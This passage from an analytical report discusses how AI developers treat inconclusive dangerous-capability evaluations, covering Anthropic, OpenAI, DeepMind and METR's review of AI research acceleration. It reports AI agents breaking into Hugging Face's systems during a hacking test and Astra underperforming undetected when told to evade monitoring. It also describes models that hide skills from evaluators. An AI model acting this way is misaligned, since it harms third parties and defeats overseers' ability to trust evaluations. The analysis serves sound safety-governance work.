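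The three grades preserve some information that the single word loses. For bullets in the FBI study, examiners gave grade A about equally often for same-gun and different-gun pairs (9.0% and 9.4%). They gave grade C to 2.6% of same-gun pairs and 26.2% of different-gun pairs, making it ten times as likely when the guns were different. Merging the grades would mix almost uninformative answers with strong evidence in the suspect's favour.

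### Applying this to AI evaluators

An AI evaluator resembles a firearms examiner more than a juror, because an evaluator reports evidence without having to decide the case. Scotland's reform is therefore no reason to remove "inconclusive" from test reports, and the complaint about stigma doesn't apply to a model.

A third verdict with no consequence of its own is a danger in AI safety decisions as well as in courts. "Not proven" was legally an acquittal with a different name. When a company releases its model on schedule after an inconclusive test, as Anthropic did when Apollo Research could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, that result has the same effect as a pass. It would have the same effect as a fail if the company always withheld the model.

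The mock juries also suggest a risk that evaluators who would otherwise report a fail may choose the softer verdict, especially if the developer is paying them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the jurors were members of the public judging two staged trials. The risk hardly applies to a trial like Ashgrove's, where a harm margin and an interval fixed in advance determine the verdict. Reviewers of safety cases have more discretion and so more opportunity to compromise.

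Evaluators could also grade inconclusive results, as the examiners do. "Inconclusive" might mean that the interval included the margin, that the model recognised the test, or that the reviewers disagreed, and each problem needs a different remedy. The report should state which conclusion the evidence favours. A director who read only "inconclusive" would not know that, in the simplified version of Ashgrove's first trial, the result was about twice as likely from a model at the harm margin as from a harmless one.

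Measuring evaluators' errors is harder than measuring firearms examiners' errors, because researchers know which gun fired a bullet but seldom know for certain what a model can do. They could reduce this problem by training some test models to have a dangerous skill and hide it, then asking evaluators to judge a set of test models without knowing which ones were dangerous. Suppose an evaluator examines 20 dangerous models, judges eight dangerous, clears one and finds 11 inconclusive. The false clearance rate is 5% if researchers count the inconclusives as correct, 11% if they leave them out, and 60% if they count them as errors.

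For a release decision, the right figure depends on what developers do by default after an inconclusive result. If they release the model, 12 of the 20 dangerous models reach the public, so the figure is 60%. If they withhold it, only one dangerous model is released and the figure is 5%, but every inconclusive result on a harmless model becomes a false alarm. Firearms researchers can't choose a figure this simply, because what follows an inconclusive result in court depends on the other evidence and on whether the jury hears about the result.

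Such a test would still be small, since an evaluator might get only a few dozen models, while Baldwin and colleagues had thousands of comparisons. If 20 of the models were dangerous and the evaluator correctly failed all 20, the evaluator could claim, at 95% confidence, only that their false clearance rate was below about 14%, and only for models like those in the test.

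## When weapons and cyberattack thresholds cannot be ruled out

When an evaluator reports "inconclusive", the developer still has to decide what to do with the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have faced that decision several times since 2025 and have usually treated the threshold as crossed. They applied the safeguards that their policies require for a dangerous model, without settling whether the model was dangerous. This is easy when the safeguards are ready, but in August 2026 OpenAI had a model that might need safeguards the company had not finished building.

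### Claude Opus 4

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each capability threshold to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL), with ASL-2 as the baseline. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

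The policy put the burden of proof on the company. A model could stay at ASL-2 only if staff made "an affirmative case" that the threshold was "sufficiently far away", according to a passage quoted by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. This created a safety margin, because a model just below the threshold would also get ASL-3.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet met this test in February 2025. But it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 protections for its next leading model before knowing whether that model would need them. Claude Opus 4, which followed in May, did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of those tasks, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological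 weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with only the internet.

Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 protections on Opus 4, although it had not established the need either. It released the model with those protections and called them a precaution. But by Anthropic's own summary of its policy, ASL-3 was required for any model not shown to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, so releasing it under ASL-2 would have broken the policy.

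The new protections included separate language models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find *universal jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that reliably defeat its safeguards. These outsiders and other red-teamers found a few that might have worked, and Anthropic developed fixes. At launch the blocking covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Treating the threshold as crossed therefore meant that Anthropic also had to prove its safeguards were good enough.

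Anthropic kept the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In practice, ASL-3 became the usual level for its leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year.

### OpenAI's biology verdicts

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the *High* level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the *Critical* level also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and the company applied its thresholds to a new model that September.

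Under the framework's rule for threshold decisions, automated test results inform a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" to gather more evidence. OpenAI's leadership then decides. If the automated test results fall below their cutoffs, the group "may conclude" that the model lacks the capability. The deep dive resembles an inconclusive verdict, but the rule sets no default for a model whose deep dive is inconclusive, and it does not require OpenAI to treat a model as High when there is doubt.

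In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having High capability in that area. It had begun strengthening its safeguards by June, when it saw its models approaching the threshold. In February 2026, it made a similar decision about cyberattacks for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

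The biology classification was still precautionary when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more than a year later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory knowledge that a novice would lack, each with a pass mark based on experts' scores.

| Test | Mark for concern | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
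| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two of the marks, and a third if its refusals count as successes. OpenAI counts them that way because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. The company thought two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative, and said studies in real laboratories might still change the conclusion.

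OpenAI has little reason to hurry those studies while the High safeguards are already running. A false alarm mainly burdens biologists. In a test of harmless biology requests, Astra wrongly refused about 2%, compared with 1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That burden is modest, but it could last indefinitely if nobody settles the question.

OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for the Critical level in biology. This level covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without human help. Astra fell short of the mark on all four of OpenAI's biological prediction tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

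Astra came closest when predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. Its other scores fell further short, such as 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI called its marks preliminary and hard to set, and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The system card also reports that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected, based largely on experiments in which OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. The verdict may well be right, since most of the scores were well short. But missing four provisional marks is weaker evidence than an affirmative case that Astra was far from the threshold.

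### Astra and cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, OpenAI asked whether it could rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks of every severity on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

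On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) did settle the question this time, stating that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in web-browser software into attacks. That score was probably inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much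 better than GPT-5.6 Sol on it and used two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. It broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

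The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 most realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never broke into a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited this result and argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems to avoid the Critical label. It instead announced the stricter verdict, but together with a finding that its safeguards were now sufficient, so the verdict did not delay the launch. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

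### Alert thresholds and open weights

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds *critical capability levels*. It also sets lower *alert thresholds*, which are test results indicating that a model may soon reach a critical capability level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes adding a broader assessment to these early-warning tests, including an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company also introduced "tracked capability levels" in some fields.

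Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in DeepMind's safety case on scheming, crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. The critical level was help significant enough to cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached this level but that a later version might within months. It released the model and sped up its work on safeguards.

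An alert threshold can give the company time to prepare, or it can allow for errors in the tests, as a guard band does. In the first case, releasing a model that has crossed the threshold is reasonable. In the second, the model might already be dangerous, and releasing it without the next safeguards treats an inconclusive result as a pass. A policy should specify which purpose its alert threshold serves.

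Reflection AI treated release as the default when it published the weights of Beam after an inconclusive trial. It could not easily have treated the threshold as crossed, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. The equivalent precaution for an open-weight developer is usually to keep the weights private.

| Model and danger | Main evidence | Verdict as stated | Action | Later change |
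|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons (May 2025) | Planning scores about 2.5 times as high; red-teamers' reports | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Release with ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 for later models too |
| ChatGPT agent, biology (July 2025) | No definitive evidence of help to novices | Treated as High | Release with High safeguards | High for later leading models too |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology (September 2026) | Three of four tests above the mark, counting refusals | Treated as High, as a precaution | Release with High safeguards | Laboratory studies may change it |
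| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks (August 2026) | Strong early results, then successful attacks on a browser and an operating system | Could not rule out Critical | Some work paused, safeguards strengthened | Critical confirmed, then release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattacks (2025) | Results above the alert threshold | Critical level not reached | Release, with faster work on safeguards | New type of level in the framework |
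| Beam, biology (2026) | Trial of 20 people with no unaided group | No material uplift | Publication of the weights | Weights cannot be recalled |

### When the next safeguards are not ready

Anthropic could apply ASL-3 on launch day because it had started building the protections before it needed them. OpenAI was less prepared for Astra. The *Preparedness Framework* describes what safeguards might look like for the High level but not for the Critical level. Until OpenAI specified Critical safeguards, the framework required it to "halt further development". OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still planning the rewrite in August 2026.

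OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models. OpenAI paused after its agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident. Smaller training runs then continued under stricter controls, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

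A strict reader of the framework could object that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had published a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it confirmed the verdict. The framework supports both readings. It requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI merely expects to become Critical, but does not specify whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger a halt.

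OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Its staff also got a much clearer rule than the one for whole models. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the burden of proof is on staff to establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

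The loss-ratio formula helps explain why the cost of safeguards matters. Suppose an unsafe model at Ashgrove would do $200 million of expected damage without the next safeguards, and that needlessly adding those safeguards, which are already developed, would cost $2 million. Ashgrove should leave them off only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 2/(2 + 200), or about 1%. Inconclusive trials could rarely justify that much confidence in the model's safety, so Ashgrove should treat the threshold as crossed.

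If the safeguards do not exist and the alternative is a halt costing $200 million, the limit rises to 50%. But a model that needs stronger safeguards can usually do more harm. If the expected damage is $20 billion, the limit falls back to about 1%, and Ashgrove should halt on about the same evidence that would have justified the cheap safeguards. A company that counted the full cost of the halt but only a small part of the public's losses would conclude that it should not halt.

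A developer that cannot implement the next safeguards therefore has a strong incentive to change the policy or to find that its model does not need them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to choose between a long halt and an unprotected release, because Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 when it launched Opus 4 and OpenAI finished its safeguards within weeks. The cases show that companies will accept extra filters and a short delay when tests are inconclusive, but this is only weak evidence that they would accept a year-long halt.

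### Critics and the companies' answers

Collman and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies assume more knowledge than the companies have. They reviewed policies from five developers, including OpenAI's 2023 version, in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series that represents only its named authors' views. They point out that a policy prescribing safeguards for models that "reach" a threshold in practice applies to models that the company *believes* have reached it. Like Barnett and Thiergart, they argue that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, so some dangerous models will look safe.

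The company partly answers this criticism by treating doubtful models as dangerous, because it no longer needs to be sure before it acts. But this works only if someone notices a reason for doubt. A model that hid its ability well enough would get a clean result and no extra safeguards. In its 2025 framework, which Collman and colleagues did not review, OpenAI accepts that any single round of testing gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and calls for a cautious upper estimate if a model deliberately underperforms. These rules are sensible, but the Safety Advisory Group can still clear a model whose scores are below the cutoffs.

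Collman and colleagues also want developers to estimate the total risk, including risks that nobody has thought of, and to state how much they will accept. They criticize Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough, and argue that poor understanding should raise the estimate of risk. They cite NASA, which publishes its estimated chances of catastrophic failure, though Feynman's criticism of such figures makes it an awkward example. Still, even a rough number would make these verdicts easier to judge. "Could not rule out" might mean a 2% or a 60% chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and the two would justify very different precautions.

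The same vagueness affects the verdict on safeguards. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might catch the rest, but the framework gives no figure that outsiders could use to check whether the combined safeguards were good enough.

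Other critics accuse the companies of weakening their promises as their models approached the thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company launched Opus 4 without fully doing so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that any change needed the board's approval. The company later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn when a model was getting close to that level. Those tests would have made it easier for outsiders to check Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

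OpenAI faced a similar charge over its 2025 framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new levels describe a model's ability before them. Fortune also reported a more worrying change, which allows OpenAI to relax its own safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI promises to announce any such move publicly, to stay more protective than the rival, and to relax its safeguards only if the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, which OpenAI itself would judge.

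Competition also weakened the commitment to stop. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic had already dropped a promise to plan its finances around a possible pause. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. That may be true, but a careless developer could make the same argument, so a policy that allows this exception must be able to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. In August, as OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, Anthropic stated that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios'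 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

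## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covered the danger of AI taking over AI research. If each model could do most of the work of building a stronger one, every other dangerous ability might arrive faster than developers could test for it. Anthropic has a capability threshold for this danger. In February 2026 the company judged that its best model had not crossed the threshold, and in November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Between these two statements, Anthropic rewrote the policy that contains the threshold and then revised the threshold's definition twice.

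### Opus 4.6 and the first doubts

Under the policy in force in early February, the relevant threshold was AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore did not rely on the verdict alone, and published a *sabotage risk report* on the danger that the model might secretly undermine the company's work. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every frontier model that was clearly more capable.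 As with the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, the company took a precaution without settling whether the model required it, though a report takes much less work than new safeguards.

Anthropic also published its first general Risk Report that month, arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

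In April, Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had not crossed the threshold either, but "with less confidence than for any prior model", according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News thread posted by andsoitis. The main evidence was that staff used the model every day and that it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

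### From lists of safeguards to a "strong argument"

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance and on fixed lists of safeguards for each AI Safety Level. A 2024 revision replaced the fixed tests with an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the threshold. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, also dropped the fixed lists for future models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, calls such lists "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe.

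In that argument, the developer of a model that automates AI research should show that nobody would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This includes teams backed by a powerful state and the developer's own insiders, up to the chief executive. The developer should also show that the model has no dangerous goals or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. By that stage AI models might be doing much of the research behind the safety argument, so Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards" and for checking whether the models have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic does not define "strong" or "very high".

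Anthropic recommends all this for the whole industry but does not promise to do it alone. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped both that promise and its commitment to pause because less careful rivals might carry on regardless. Instead, it now sets public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

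The recommendation therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer but sets no default for Anthropic if it fails to make the argument. Anthropic reserves the right to pause, but the recommendation does not require it to.

### What counts as crossing the threshold

The July policy gives two ways for a model to cross the AI research threshold. One is *substitution*, in which Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is *dramatic acceleration*, which requires that AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help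 from AI.

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, computing power normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient (81/3), which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

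Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour faster algorithmic progress would take. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If computing power matters as much as labour, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it would take nine times as much labour. By the same reasoning, if a company's researchers got twice as much done, its algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and its models only about 1.2 times as fast.

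The threshold in version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one without specifying what kind of progress, so some readers thought that doubling researchers' productivity might be enough to meet it. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic meant progress in the models' overall capabilities.

Version 3.4 also clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, and AI tools restored it to normal, AI would have doubled the rate without crossing the threshold. Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue at the same speed, and it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration. That aim is reasonable, but the revision also removed one possible way of crossing the threshold. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before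 the date on which the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models.

### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

The policy uses several phrases for how strong evidence must be, and Anthropic defines none of them. Three of the policy's commitments depend on competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the AI research threshold.

| Clause | What someone has to show | Evidence required | If the evidence is inconclusive |
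|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Models could replace all research staff | Anthropic must "determine" it | Threshold not crossed |
| Acceleration: rate | Progress has doubled | Anthropic must "observe or expect" it | Threshold not crossed |
| Acceleration: cause | Automated research is a substantial cause | "Plausible" | This part is usually met |
| Acceleration: trend | Progress will speed up further | "Seems likely" | Threshold not crossed |
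| Anthropic in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | "Clear evidence" | No duty to delay |
| Careful competitors | All competitors with such models can argue strongly that risk is contained | "Strong evidence" | No duty to delay |
| Better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | "Strong evidence" | No duty to match it |
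| Industry recommendation | Catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong argument" | Recommendation not met |

"Plausible" is a low standard, and it favours caution because a model can be found to have crossed the threshold even when the cause is in doubt. The competitor commitments set a high standard, which works against caution. If Anthropic had a clear lead, it would delay its models until it had a strong argument that they were safe. But this applies only if there is "clear evidence" that no rival is close, and rivals keep their progress secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these commitments apply and will have to use its judgement.

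The commitments also leave a gap. If Anthropic and one careless rival both had highly capable models, neither duty to delay would apply, because Anthropic would not be in the lead and its competitors would not all be careful. This situation worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy.

The chief executive and the *responsible scaling officer*, who runs the policy, give final approval to each Risk Report and to the plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees help choose the board. The board and the trust must approve a report only if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

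Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A finding that no model has crossed the threshold therefore also removes this requirement. The trust can still ask for a review, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

### Just below two

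The August report covered an unreleased system that Anthropic called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared to be more powerful than the company's best public models, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Withholding a model from the public can prevent customers from misusing it, but does little to reduce the risk this threshold covers, because the model can speed up research as soon as the company's own staff have it.

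In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

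METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both findings can be true because models can cross an early warning threshold before they become very dangerous.

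On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's researchers and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

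| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report, August | Below 2 |
| Anthropic, private report, August | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| METR, from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR, main analysis of the index, October | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
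| METR, overall judgement, October | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these figures. If Anthropic applied an interval rule with 2 as the margin, METR's main analysis would be inconclusive. The choice of baseline adds more doubt, because the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress. METR instead compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which Brinsa notes may have been slow for Anthropic.

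The verdict therefore depends on the burden of proof, much as it did for the Schaffer family. Under the 2024 rule, Anthropic could hardly have made an affirmative case that 1.97 was far enough from 2. Under the July policy, a model crosses the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has, so the company can accept that a crossing is plausible and still report that the model has not crossed it.

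METR's evidence on the cause fits the threshold more easily. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. On that estimate, if progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI's contribution alone would not have doubled the old rate, but the policy requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling.

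Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also quotes a statement in Anthropic's S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. This wording is hard to reconcile with a confident "not crossed", because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Anthropic could reply that "may" is weaker than "expect", and that companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might happen.

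Anthropic did not dispute most of METR's findings. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of them matched his view and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". If the speed-up is that hard to measure, a threshold set at exactly twofold is a poor basis for a yes-or-no verdict.

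### Redactions and adverse inference

Readers cannot check much of METR's study. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Those details bear directly on whether the acceleration is likely to continue, which is part of the threshold.

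If a party withholds relevant evidence that it controls, a court may draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. An early example is *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the finest quality. Courts usually do not draw the inference if the party has a good reason for withholding the evidence, such as a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. If the evidence contains trade secrets, a judge can let the other side's experts examine it under an order not to disclose them.

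METR was in a similar position to such an expert. Unlike the goldsmith, Anthropic showed METR the evidence and let it publish a conclusion less favourable than the company's own. Assuming the worst about all the redacted material would therefore be unfair, and it would discourage other developers from giving evaluators access.

An adverse inference is easier to justify for the sentence in the private Risk Report about plausibly exceeding a factor of two. That sentence contains no technical secret, and Anthropic later let METR make the substance of it public. Readers in August saw "not yet by a factor of 2" without the accompanying doubt. Had they known, they could fairly have concluded that Anthropic was less sure than it sounded.

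A milder rule would give a developer no credit for evidence it withholds. It would treat the claim "below two" as unsupported, whereas an adverse inference would treat it as false. The milder rule is a better fit for AI companies, because they often have honest reasons for secrecy but should not benefit from evidence that nobody else can examine.

Anthropic also influenced what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment for the study, but acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic had more control over an earlier review of another part of the Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section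 in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. Reviewers would have more freedom in a compulsory review under Anthropic's policy, because they could publish anything except confidential information.

### Evidence before verification

Some proposals for slowing AI development would have outside evaluators verify companies' safety claims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute and scientists have no settled way to measure the danger. Cotra wants companies and evaluators to produce much more evidence first and to publish as much of it as they can.

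Publication would let competitors copy safety methods that work, since legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. It would also bring in scientists who bear the risk of a catastrophe but gain little from faster development. Finally, it would expose weak evaluators, because nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether an evaluator investigated well or was too friendly to the company.

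METR's study partly meets this standard. Outsiders can argue about the index, the baseline and the choice of models, and some did within days, but they cannot evaluate the reasons for the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full evidence is stronger than the public part, but readers cannot check this.

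The main objection to publishing everything, raised by Anthropic itself, is that the details could speed up its rivals. This is a serious objection when the danger is that AI research moves too fast. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer but thought the study was worth having even with them. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. Legislators could then see the evidence without handing it to competitors, though outside scientists still could not check it.

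### Was the rewrite a mistake?

The best argument for the new policy is that it produced the evidence for this dispute. The old policy required a list of safeguards once a model crossed a threshold, but Anthropic can no longer specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed it or which safeguards will be enough. Under the new policy, a Risk Report has to set out the company's reasoning, which critics can then challenge. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first, but came to think that Anthropic was disclosing a lot of information that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

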